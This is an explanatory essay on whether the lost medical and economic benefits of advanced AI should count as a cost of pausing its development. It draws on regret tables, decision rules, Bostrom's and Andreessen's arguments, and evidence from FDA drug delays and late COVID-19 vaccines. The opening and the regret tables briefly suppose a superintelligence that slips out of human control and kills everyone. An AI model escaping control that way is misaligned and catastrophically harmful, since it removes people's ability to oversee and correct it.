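# Counting the forgone benefits of advanced AI as a cost of pausing its development

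## How a regret table records a missed benefit

Advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might cure diseases and make economies grow much faster. It might also slip out of human control and kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose aims conflict with human values.

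Because of that danger, some people want to pause AI development or stop it for good. Their opponents reply that a pause would also mean lost lives, discoveries and income, since the benefits of AI would arrive late or never. A benefit given up by choosing something else is called a forgone benefit. Forgone benefits are hard to count because, for example, there is no record of the patients a medicine would have saved if someone had invented it. They can be entered in a regret table, a tool from decision theory, which is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts one does not know. The table lists the missed benefit of pausing beside the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units.

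### The choice and its payoffs

Suppose a single authority decides for the whole world whether to build advanced AI or pause permanently, which means never building it. The result also depends on whether the AI would prove safe or fatal, which the authority cannot check in advance. Decision theorists call these possibilities states of nature, or states. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, builds a decision problem from a list of acts, a list of states and a function that gives the payoff, meaning the amount of welfare that results from each act in each state.

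Three payoffs are enough to describe the AI decision. S is the payoff of successful AI, Q that of the status quo without it, and D that of disaster, where S > Q > D.

| | AI would be safe | AI would be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Build | S | D |
| Pause permanently | Q | Q |

Pausing yields Q in both columns, since an AI that nobody builds can neither help nor harm anyone.

Building does better than the alternative in the left column and worse in the right. If one act did at least as well as the other in both states, and better in one, the authority could simply choose it. Without such an act, the authority faces what Manski calls the "fundamentally hard part" of decision making under uncertainty.

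### Choosing with and without probabilities

An authority that trusts its probabilities can choose the act with the larger expected value, which is the sum of the act's payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. But nobody has built a superintelligence before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one would be fatal. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use "ambiguity" for a situation in which someone can list the states but does not put probabilities on them, and they give "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms. A standard view in economics is that such situations do not exist. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that they do and mentions AI as a possible example.

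The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a rule for choosing the act with the best worst-case payoff, without using probabilities. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, criticised the pessimism of considering only worst cases. He suggested another rule, now called minimax regret. The regret of an act in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's payoff. Minimax regret means choosing the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

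In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) works through a small case with three acts and payoffs in dollars. The version below gives the regrets in brackets.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 (0) | 10 (20) | 2 (5) | 2 | 20 |
| Act 2 | 1 (9) | 30 (0) | 1 (6) | 1 | 9 |
| Act 3 | 4 (6) | 18 (12) | 7 (0) | 4 | 12 |

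The best payoff in state 2 is 30 dollars, so act 1, which pays 10, has a regret of 20 in that state. Minimax regret selects act 2 because the other two acts miss part of the 30 dollars it pays in state 2. Maximin does not count missed gains, and it selects act 3 and ranks act 2 last.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called regret "loss" because the word "regret" seemed to him charged with emotion and likely to mislead readers into thinking that the person must find out what he missed. This matters for AI because a world that paused for good would never learn whether the AI would have been safe. Bonanno develops a version of the rule in which a person has regret only if she comes to know that another act would have been better. Under that version, pausing carries no regret in the AI table, since those who paused could never rule out that they had escaped a disaster. The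 forgone benefit is then not counted, and the authority pauses whatever the numbers in the table. The analysis below therefore uses Savage's reading, in which regret measures a shortfall whether or not anybody notices it, so that the missed benefit counts against pausing.

Planners already use the rule, sometimes calling it "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, cite applications to flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. They find the rule attractive because it gives weight to scenarios in which the decision makes a real difference, and because it lets a public body follow a clear procedure without assigning probabilities. Assigning them might expose the body to suspicions of favouring one firm over another.

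### The AI decision as a table of regrets

The regret in each cell of the AI table is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff the authority got. If the AI would be safe, the best payoff is S, and an authority that paused got Q. Its regret is S − Q, the forgone benefit B. If the AI would be fatal, the best payoff is Q, and an authority that built got D. Its regret is Q − D, the catastrophic loss L.

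| | AI would be safe | AI would be fatal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | L = Q − D | L |
| Pause permanently | B = S − Q | 0 | B |

An authority that follows minimax regret will thus build exactly when B exceeds L. Manski derives the same kind of comparison for a planner who must give everyone the same one of two treatments and knows only bounds on each one's effect. The planner works out the most that each treatment could fall short of the other and chooses the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. If one treatment is certain to produce Q and the other could produce anything from D to S, his condition reduces to comparing B with L.

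Maximin gives a different result. It compares only the worst payoff from each option, which is D for building and Q for pausing, and because Q is larger, the authority pauses. S plays no part in the comparison, so successful AI could double human welfare or multiply it a millionfold without changing the decision. The size of the disaster doesn't matter either, as long as D is below Q. If S is 100, Q is 60 and D is 59, maximin still favours the pause, giving up a possible gain of 40 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Anderson and Zachary criticise worst-case rules for letting a tiny improvement in one bad scenario outweigh large improvements nearly everywhere else. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* makes a related objection, that eliminating the worst case is a mistake when it also eliminates large benefits or potential "miracles".

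Minimax regret and maximin always agree when the best attainable payoff is the same in every state. Savage notes that Wald regarded problems in which this payoff is zero as typical. In the AI table, the best payoff is S in one column and Q in the other, and the two differ by B, the forgone benefit. If B were zero, the two rules would agree.

Savage's case against maximin concerns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of value whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 if it is defective, through injury, and gains 1 if it is sound. A follower of maximin discards the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage thought absurd. A follower of minimax regret also discards an untested ladder, since using a defective one has a regret of 9 and discarding a sound one has a regret of only 2. But if there is a free test that errs one time in twenty, acting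 on its result has an average regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Both are well under 2, so the follower of minimax regret now acts on the test. The follower of maximin does not, because doing so would lose 1.45 on average if the ladder is defective, instead of 1.

The equivalent for AI would be evidence from safety research. Under maximin, such evidence could justify building only if it removed all doubt. Minimax regret may have the same flaw. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports that Parmigiani suggested this in 1992.

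### The link to expected value

Now let the authority have a probability after all, and call it p, the probability that the AI would be fatal. Building has an expected value of (1 − p)S + pD, and pausing has Q for certain. Building is better when

(1 − p)S + pD > Q.

Subtracting Q from both sides, and splitting it into (1 − p)Q and pQ, leaves

(1 − p)B > pL, or p < B/(B + L).

The risk cutoff, B/(B + L), is the highest probability of catastrophe at which building still has the higher expected value. It is above 50% exactly when B is larger than L, which is also the condition for minimax regret to favour building in this table. Minimax regret is meant for people without probabilities, but here it gives the same choice as maximising expected value with a 50% probability on each state.

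Some numbers make the differences plainer. Both columns below have S = 100 and D = 0, and only the status quo changes.

| | Q = 60 | Q = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefit B | 40 | 60 |
| Catastrophic loss L | 60 | 40 |
| Risk cutoff | 40% | 60% |
| Choice under maximin | Pause | Pause |
| Choice under minimax regret | Pause | Build |
| Choice by expected value, 10% risk | Build | Build |
| Choice by expected value, 50% risk | Pause | Build |
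| Choice by expected value, 65% risk | Pause | Pause |

Under minimax regret, the choice depends only on whether Q is above or below 50, the midpoint between disaster and success. Someone using this rule will pause if they think life without advanced AI is already more than halfway from extinction to the best AI could bring, and build if they think it is less than halfway. Two people can therefore choose differently even if they agree entirely about how dangerous AI is.

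Minimax regret is also not reliably the cautious option. With Q at 60 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, it favours a pause that expected value would reject. With Q at 40 and a 65% risk, expected value favours a pause, but minimax regret favours building an AI that will more likely than not kill everyone. Anderson and Zachary describe minimax rules as inherently conservative. This is true with respect to regret, but if the forgone benefit is large enough, pausing has the larger maximum regret and the rule favours building.

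The regret table adds nothing for anyone who has probabilities for the states. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost, because the best payoff in each state is the same whichever act one picks. The expected-value comparison already includes the forgone benefit, as the gap between S and Q. Computing the expected value of building and then also subtracting B from the value of pausing would count the same benefit twice.

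In a two-by-two table, minimax regret makes the same choice as even odds, but this match does not carry over to larger problems. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) compared climate policies across 100 combined models of the climate and the economy, to which they did not want to assign probabilities. The minimax-regret policy reached full decarbonisation by 2050, nearly thirty years before a policy that gave every model equal weight. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount had a maximum regret about fifteen times as high as emitting 500 billion tonnes less than the ideal. In the AI table's terms, the climate problem has a small B (the cost of cutting emissions more than proved necessary) and a very large L.

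### Doubts about the rule, and what the table takes for granted

Savage did not think the minimax regret rule held in general. He imagined an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone would have been happy to bet against obsolescence. The rule makes no use of what the person knows about the odds. He thought it tends to seem acceptable when the largest loss from the recommended act is quite small compared with the possible losses from other serious options, so that one can answer a critic by pointing to how little is at stake. The AI table does not meet this condition, because with Q at 60 the recommended act risks a regret of 40 and the rejected act a regret of 60.

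The coin toss in that example is a legitimate option. Wald and Savage both let the decision maker leave the choice to chance, and a lottery can lower the largest expected regret. If the authority builds with probability q, its expected regret is (1 − q)B when the AI would be safe and qL when it would be fatal. The two are equal at q = B/(B + L), the same fraction as the risk cutoff. With B at 40 and L at 60, the authority builds with a 40% chance and has an expected regret of 24 in either state. Manski derives the corresponding fraction for treatments, where it is the share of the population that should receive one of them. Splitting patients between two treatments is a sensible hedge, but a fatal AI would not kill only 40% of the population. It is also hard to imagine a government using a weighted lottery to decide, so the plain choice between building and pausing seems the right one to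 study.

The table also needs a single scale of value for S, Q and D. Bonanno measures regret with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which is built from a person's choices among gambles. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the ratio of B to L, which depends only on where Q lies between D and S. To find Q, one asks how high a risk of disaster the person would accept for the chance of success before preferring the status quo. That risk is the cutoff. Saying that B exceeds L is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that AI would bring enormous benefits, because it means that one would accept a better-than-even chance of catastrophe in exchange for the remaining chance of successful AI.

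The result also depends on which states go into the table. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Once listed, a state counts in full, however unlikely it is, so an enthusiast can enlarge B by adding a future in which AI abolishes disease, and a pessimist can enlarge L by adding one worse than extinction. Dominitz and Manski want the list to reflect credible information, without assuming what nobody knows or ignoring what people do know, but they concede that "credible" is hard to define.

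Pausing yields Q in both columns only if the pause and the status quo both last forever. A temporary pause would postpone the benefit rather than forfeit it, and adding a temporary pause to the table as a third act can change which act minimax regret selects. If a rival kept building during the pause, the authority that paused could still end up with S or D.

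## The argument that slowing AI costs lives, and the objections to counting them

In public debate, people usually express the forgone benefit as a death toll. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder". He was thinking of car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime as well as ordinary illness. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* took the passage to cover any pause in AI development, and pointed out that early investors in AI would be among those who gain most from it. Their financial interest is a reason to check the claim, but doesn't make it false. A bigger problem is the word "any", because a week's delay that prevented a catastrophe would save far more people than it killed, and Andreessen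 doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh the forgone benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that people will go on dying if nobody builds superintelligence. Bostrom is replying in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban. He answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

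Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building advanced AI to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play walks away unharmed. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a risk of dying that is small on any given day but accumulates. The operation could kill the patient at once or bring many years of better health. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but the patient might die first.

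The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Every living person will die, but new generations replace the dead, and ordinary disease is not about to end the species. Bostrom knows this and chooses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His patient also decides for himself, whereas the AI surgeon would operate on everyone at once, including healthy children who could wait. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. He also says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

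The argument returned in the autumn of 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported. Replying to one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the Townhall opinion column *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warned that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights and late diagnoses. On the internet forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026) disagreed in *Live disagreements with people around me*, on the same forum, calling the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. It is hard to judge between these positions without numerical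 estimates.

### Counting the deaths

A toll of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. A year's delay would cost that many lives only if AI would eventually prevent every death. Bostrom's models come close to assuming this, because in them successful AI cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone with more modest hopes can put in a smaller share. If N is the number of deaths per year, s the share that AI would finally prevent, and d the delay in years, then

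deaths attributable to the delay = N × s × d.

With 62 million deaths a year, a share of 10% and a delay of one year, the result is 6.2 million.

The formula omits how quickly the new treatments spread, which may seem odd because hospitals take time to adopt new drugs. Suppose AI-designed treatments take five years to reach everyone who needs them, and a pause delays the start of that process by one year.

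| Year | Deaths prevented without the pause | Deaths prevented with the pause | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 1.24 million |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 1.24 million |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 1.24 million |
| 4 | 8% | 6% | 1.24 million |
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 1.24 million |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.2 million |

If the treatments took fifty years to spread, the gap would be only 0.2 percentage points in any one year, or 124,000 deaths, but it would last fifty years, so the total would again be 6.2 million. On a graph, the pause moves the curve of prevented deaths to the right by d years without changing its shape. The area between the two curves is s times d, however steeply they rise. Slow adoption therefore does not answer the argument, but it does mean that most of the deaths from a one-year pause would come after the pause had ended, when few people would connect them with it.

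The calculation assumes that the benefits would grow at the same pace after a pause as they would without one. If hospitals and regulators used the pause to prepare, they might roll out treatments faster afterwards, and fewer lives would be lost to the delay.

Counting deaths is also crude, because medicine can only postpone death. Someone cured of heart failure at 85 may die of something else at 87. If preventing each death would add five years of life, 6.2 million deaths amount to 31 million lost years, and if it would add forty, they amount to 248 million.

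A one-year pause that leads to 6.2 million deaths would still save lives on balance, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. This assumes that only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count and that each death counts the same. The required reduction is small, which gives some support to Grace's word "minuscule".

Opponents of a pause get a different answer by assuming better medicine and a longer delay. Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve it, saving 80 million lives on average. If AI would have prevented every death, 620 million people would die during the pause who could have been saved, so people alive today would be much better off without it. These are real people, including the parents and grandparents of people who now favour a pause. But if AI would have prevented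 only 10% of deaths, the pause would lead to 62 million deaths, fewer than the 80 million it averts. The argument that delay harms people alive today is therefore strongest if AI stops ageing, and much weaker if it only produces better drugs for particular diseases.

### What the count assumes

The figure of 6.2 million deaths applies only if the AI turns out to be safe (the left-hand column of the regret table). An authority that puts the probability of a fatal AI at 10% should expect about 5.6 million deaths from a one-year delay. If each of those people would otherwise have lived another forty years, the expected loss is about 223 million years of life. But if the AI is going to be fatal whenever it arrives (the right-hand column), the pause gives everyone on Earth an extra year. A 10% chance of 8 billion extra years is an expected gain of 800 million years. On these numbers, even a pause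 that did nothing to make AI safer would add more life than it took away. The result reverses only if each prevented death adds more than about 143 years of life, so the argument again depends on a cure for ageing.

The count is also correct only if nobody finds the cure by other means. If ordinary research would reach the same treatment two years after AI would have, a five-year pause adds two years' worth of deaths instead of five. This matters even more for a permanent pause, because without another source of cures the total grows forever. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, from ordinary medicine or from weaker AI, could justify a much longer wait. Confidence that one was coming could be enough, because people could then expect to live through a longer delay. He finds such a breakthrough more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away, but he models its effects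 without estimating how likely it is.

The argument also assumes that a pause would delay medical progress, but the pauses people actually propose might delay only part of it. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a November 2026 discussion in which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Training is the stage at which a company builds a model's abilities, and the largest runs produce the most capable general-purpose models. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He also said that the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none.

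Many of the tools in the Townhall column would remain available during a pause of this kind. The column cites 1,614 AI medical devices authorised by the US regulator, including software that spots heart attacks the usual criteria miss. Its objection that the political debate lumps such tools together with the most powerful general models is reasonable. But it also describes a case in which a general-purpose model helped in the search for antibiotics. An exemption for narrow tools would not protect discoveries that might come from future general models, so the pause would still forgo some benefits, though fewer.

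In the regret table, the exemption raises Q, the payoff of pausing. In the earlier case, Q was 40, the forgone benefit B was 60, the catastrophic loss L was 40, and minimax regret favoured building. If narrow medical AI is worth 15 units even during a pause, Q rises to 55. B then falls to 45, and L rises to 55 because a fatal AI would now destroy a better world. Minimax regret now favours pausing, and the risk cutoff drops from 60% to 45%. An opponent of pausing who counts every benefit of medical AI as lost is arguing against a policy that Hendrycks does not propose.

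Finally, d is the delay in the arrival of treatments, which need not equal the length of the pause. wolajacy thinks it could be far longer, because rapid progress depends on a huge flow of investment. On this account, if a pause interrupted that flow, investors would be scared off and restarting would be difficult. Progress would then depend on Moore's law, the slow long-run improvement in computer chips. If a one-year pause led to a ten-year slump, then with a share of 10% the toll would be 62 million. Grace thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out, in case he can never get warm again. Her comparison is a good answer to the fear of a permanent pause, because people who want the benefits of AI will still want them later, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of a ten-year slump.

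The delay in benefits could also be shorter than the pause. If a backlog of clinical trials is holding up new drugs, discovering more drugs a year later may delay patients' treatment by less than a year.

### Lost compared with what?

People who say that a pause in AI development "costs" lives are treating uninterrupted development as the baseline, the situation from which they measure gains and losses. Someone who uses the present world as the baseline would say that a pause costs nothing and that AI offers a gain with some danger. The two may agree about every possible future and disagree only about the baseline. Critics complain that supporters of the argument have picked their preferred policy as the baseline and then presented every departure from it as a loss.

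This is a fair complaint about the slogan, but it does little to undermine the regret table. Regrets are differences between payoffs, so they stay the same wherever the zero is set. With S at 100, Q at 60 and D at 0, B is 40 and L is 60. If the present world counts as zero instead, S becomes 40 and D becomes −60. If successful AI counts as zero, Q becomes −40 and D becomes −100. B remains 40 and L remains 60 in both cases, so relabeling a missed gain as a loss can't settle the argument.

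The payoffs still depend on facts about what would happen without advanced AI. Bostrom argues that this world is not safe either, since people keep dying and he expects other new technologies to become more dangerous. If he is right, Q is lower than it looks, which makes B larger and L smaller. But medicine and incomes would probably keep improving without advanced AI, which raises Q. The hospitals that AI might make possible in 2060 should therefore be compared with the hospitals that would exist in 2060 without it, rather than with today's.

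### Harms short of death

Advanced AI could do a lot of damage without killing anyone. It might put many people out of work, disrupt elections or concentrate power in a few companies. A pause would delay these harms and give governments time to prepare. Counting only deaths leaves out these benefits and so makes a pause look worse than it is.

Supporters of faster development can answer that the count omits benefits too. AI might relieve pain, shorten illnesses and make people richer, and none of that appears in a death toll. The Townhall column cites an estimate that wider use of AI would cut healthcare spending by roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year. A pause could also cause harm. At the discussion Constantin describes, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom has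 a similar worry about the controls a pause would need. He adds that a pause could cause a recession, or shift AI work from civilians to the military if governments exempted national security.

All of these belong in the payoffs, and even modest changes can reverse the decision. Suppose again that S = 100, Q = 40 and D = 0, but that unemployment and the concentration of power reduce S, the value of successful AI, to 75. B falls from 60 to 35, just below the catastrophic loss L of 40, and minimax regret switches from building to pausing. If enforcing the pause also takes so much surveillance that Q falls to 30, B becomes 45 and L becomes 30, so the rule favours building again. Nobody knows these quantities nearly this precisely, but counting only deaths gives all these other effects a value of zero, which is surely wrong.

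A temporary pause mostly postpones the harms AI would do, along with its benefits. If AI would destroy a certain number of jobs each year, a one-year pause saves one year's worth of jobs, by the same reasoning as for deaths. It saves more only if people use the time to find ways to prevent the losses.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Another objection is to Andreessen's word "murder." A murderer kills someone, but a government that pauses AI leaves people to die of diseases they already have. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure does not harm the patients who needed it, because they had no claim on her work. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and many people think doing harm is worse even when the outcome is the same. On that view, a fatal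 AI would be a harm its builders did to everyone, while missed cures would be benefits they failed to provide.

But a compulsory pause differs from retirement because it stops other people from working. If a gunman forces a surgeon to stop operating, the patient dies of his illness, yet most people would say that the gunman harmed him. A company that chooses not to train a larger model resembles the scientist who retires, while a government that forbids the training is closer to the gunman. For a government, the distinction between doing and allowing harm may even favor not pausing, since imposing a pause actively blocks cures, whereas letting companies build a fatal AI allows a disaster. People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it could end up praising a company for stopping voluntarily and condemning the law that made its competitors stop too.

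The gunman example leaves out the danger to other people. An ambulance driver might want to race through a crowded market to save a patient. A police officer who stops the ambulance blocks a rescue, and the patient may die. Hardly anyone would call the officer a murderer if the crowd was in serious danger, but the patient's family would have good reason to be furious if the street was almost empty. Whether it is wrong to block a rescue depends on how much danger the rescue creates for others. Calling a pause murder assumes that this danger is small in the case of AI, which is what people disagree about.

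In the regret table, a million deaths from diseases that AI would have cured lower the payoff by as much as a million similar deaths caused by AI. This seems to me mostly a merit when a public authority is using the table.

A patient who dies because a treatment isn't available loses as much as one who dies from a bad treatment. Officials tend to get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, which can make them too cautious. Listing the harm from both mistakes in one table, in the same units, corrects for that.

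This is a fault if one believes that imposing a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it is especially wrong. Someone with that view can still use the table by giving the catastrophic loss extra weight. If the weight is w, the risk cutoff becomes B/(B + wL). With B at 60 and L at 40, counting the catastrophe double lowers the cutoff from 60% to 43% and switches the minimax regret choice from building to pausing. But an authority that maximises expected value and puts the risk at 10% would go on building unless w exceeded 13.5.

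The weight can also be counted twice by accident if Q comes from asking people what risk of disaster they would accept. People who dislike causing a disaster more than failing to prevent one may already have named a lower risk for that reason, and multiplying L by w would then count that preference again.

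## Evidence from medicine and the economy on what delay costs

The death toll of a pause depends mostly on the share of deaths that AI would prevent, which nobody can observe yet. But researchers have estimated the harm from earlier delays, mainly for drugs that American regulators held back and COVID-19 vaccines that reached some countries late.

### Drugs that came late or never

In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the agency's 180-day limit for making a decision. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients lost as a result.

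Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year before the law and only 16 a year after it. Something other than the law could have caused the fall, so Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies introduce more drugs when prescription sales and spending on doctors grow, and fewer when many drugs are already on the market. Using figures for the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Britain, which had not passed the law, provides a check on this result. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

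The missing drugs might have been the useless ones the law was meant to keep out. Peltzman tested this by looking at hospitals, whose buyers ought to know more than the average doctor. A year after launch, drugs introduced just before the law had 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but under 6% inside, as if the expert buyers doubted that they worked. After four years the hospital share had risen to 12%, so the experts had mostly accepted them. Peltzman concluded that the law cut good and bad drugs alike, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. He put the value of the lost drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, well above what patients saved on ineffective ones. The net effect resembled a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

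Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agrees that regulation did more harm than good but thinks Peltzman blamed it for too much. The slowdown in new drugs started months before the law took effect, and other countries had one too. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The comparison with Britain partly answers this objection, because American drug introductions fell by half relative to British ones. Gieringer also distrusts sales as a measure of health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well.

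Using death records and the opinions of medical experts, Gieringer estimated that new drugs lowered the American death rate by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. He tried to leave out improvements that would have happened anyway. Deaths from tuberculosis, for example, had been falling by 4% a year since long before the drugs existed. By his estimate, the drugs lowered the death rate by an average of about 2 to 4 deaths per 100,000 each year over those 27 years. A one-year delay keeps patients one year behind for as long as that improvement continues, which in a population of 200 million means 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths per decade. Gieringer admits that his figures for most diseases are best guesses, though he could check the one for strokes against surveys of blood-pressure drug use.

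His estimate also suggests what share of deaths medical progress prevents. About 870 in 100,000 Americans died in 1977. Without the new drugs, the figure would have been between 920 and 972, so 27 years of drug research had prevented between 5% and 11% of deaths. The 10% share used for AI in the earlier examples would thus match roughly a quarter of a century of drug discovery.

Gieringer's most striking case is timolol, a heart drug known as a beta blocker. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a study had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died as a result of those seven months. He adds that there had been evidence for beta blockers since 1974, which would put the deaths from the whole delay at 45,000 to 70,000. This larger figure is doubtful because it assumes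 that doctors would have acted on the early evidence. They could already have legally prescribed a similar drug, on sale since 1968, but were reluctant to do so without official approval. It is hard to say how much of that reluctance to blame on the FDA.

Slow approval also prevents deaths. Gieringer estimates that thalidomide would have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 Americans if the FDA had approved it, and that a highly concentrated asthma inhaler sold in Britain might have killed 8,000. He judges these losses smaller than those from delay, but one bad approval could change that. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx, on sale in the United States from 1999 to 2004, caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease there. If 44% of them were fatal, Vioxx killed 39,000 to 62,000 people, about as many as a one-year delay kills in a decade by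 Gieringer's estimate.

### Late vaccines

Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that a late vaccine is easier to study because it protects against a known disease, while nobody knows which diseases Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year would have treated. He calculates the cost of a hypothetical six-month delay to COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. If the disease kills 500,000 people a year and a vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths, the delay leads to 225,000 more deaths. Mulligan values each life at $2.1 million, for a total of $0.47 trillion. He starts from a standard figure of about $10 million per American life and reduces it because the people who died of COVID-19 had an average of only about four healthy years left, compared with nineteen for the population as a whole. Without that reduction, the same delay would cost about $2.2 trillion.

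The calculation assumes a steady death rate, but COVID-19 came in waves. In *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023) modelled the epidemic in each of twenty poorer countries, fitted the models to recorded deaths from October 2020 to October 2021, and reran them with different vaccination campaigns. The table compares their results with those of three more local studies.

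| Place | Change from what happened | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty poorer countries | Vaccination at the US rate | 54–94% |
| Twenty poorer countries | US starting date, same number of doses | 6–50% |
| Brazil, people over 60 | Earlier start | 47,000 |
| Rio de Janeiro | Start 10 days earlier, daily rate 25% faster | 15,129 |
| Rio de Janeiro | Start 30 days earlier, daily rate 25% faster | 31,657 |
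| New South Wales, people over 50 | Everyone vaccinated by 28 July 2021 | 440 |

The first two rows show why it matters to separate delay from scarcity. Poorer countries got their vaccines one to four months after the United States, but they also got far fewer of them, and the shortage did more damage than the wait. For Brazil, *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* uses deaths among younger adults to track the course of the epidemic, so that a new wave of infections does not look like an effect of the vaccine. The campaign saved about 58,000 older people in seven months, and the 47,000 in the table would have been in addition to those.

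Both scenarios for Rio in *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* assume the same faster-than-actual pace of vaccination, but one starts twenty days sooner, so the gap of about 16,500 deaths between them is the effect of the earlier start. The New South Wales figure reflects coverage more than delay, and *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns* gives it a range of 10 to 890. Estimates that compare the real campaign with a world without vaccines, as in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, measure the benefit of having vaccines and are little guide to the harm from getting them later.

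In an epidemic, the number of deaths a delay causes depends heavily on when the delay happens. Gozzi and colleagues found that Morocco, which started vaccinating against COVID-19 about two months after the United States, would have avoided half its deaths with an earlier start, because more people would have been protected before the Delta variant arrived. Heart disease and cancer kill at a much steadier rate, so multiplying yearly deaths by the length of the delay is reasonable for them. If advanced AI would have stopped a new pandemic, a short pause at the wrong moment could lead to far more deaths than that method suggests.

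### How quickly AI could lower death rates

In the best-known optimistic forecast, the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the five to ten years after systems become more capable than top scientists in most fields. He expected this to include cures for most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. At Davos in January 2025, he again said that such a doubling might be possible within five to ten years. He has since called for slower development of the most capable models, which is compatible with the forecast.

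Amodei's main reason is that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap genome sequencing, account for much of the progress in biology. Small groups of talented people often made these discoveries, sometimes years later than they could have. Millions of AI researchers who could also direct laboratory work might make such discoveries at ten times the usual rate. He accepts that experiments on living things take time. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any difference.

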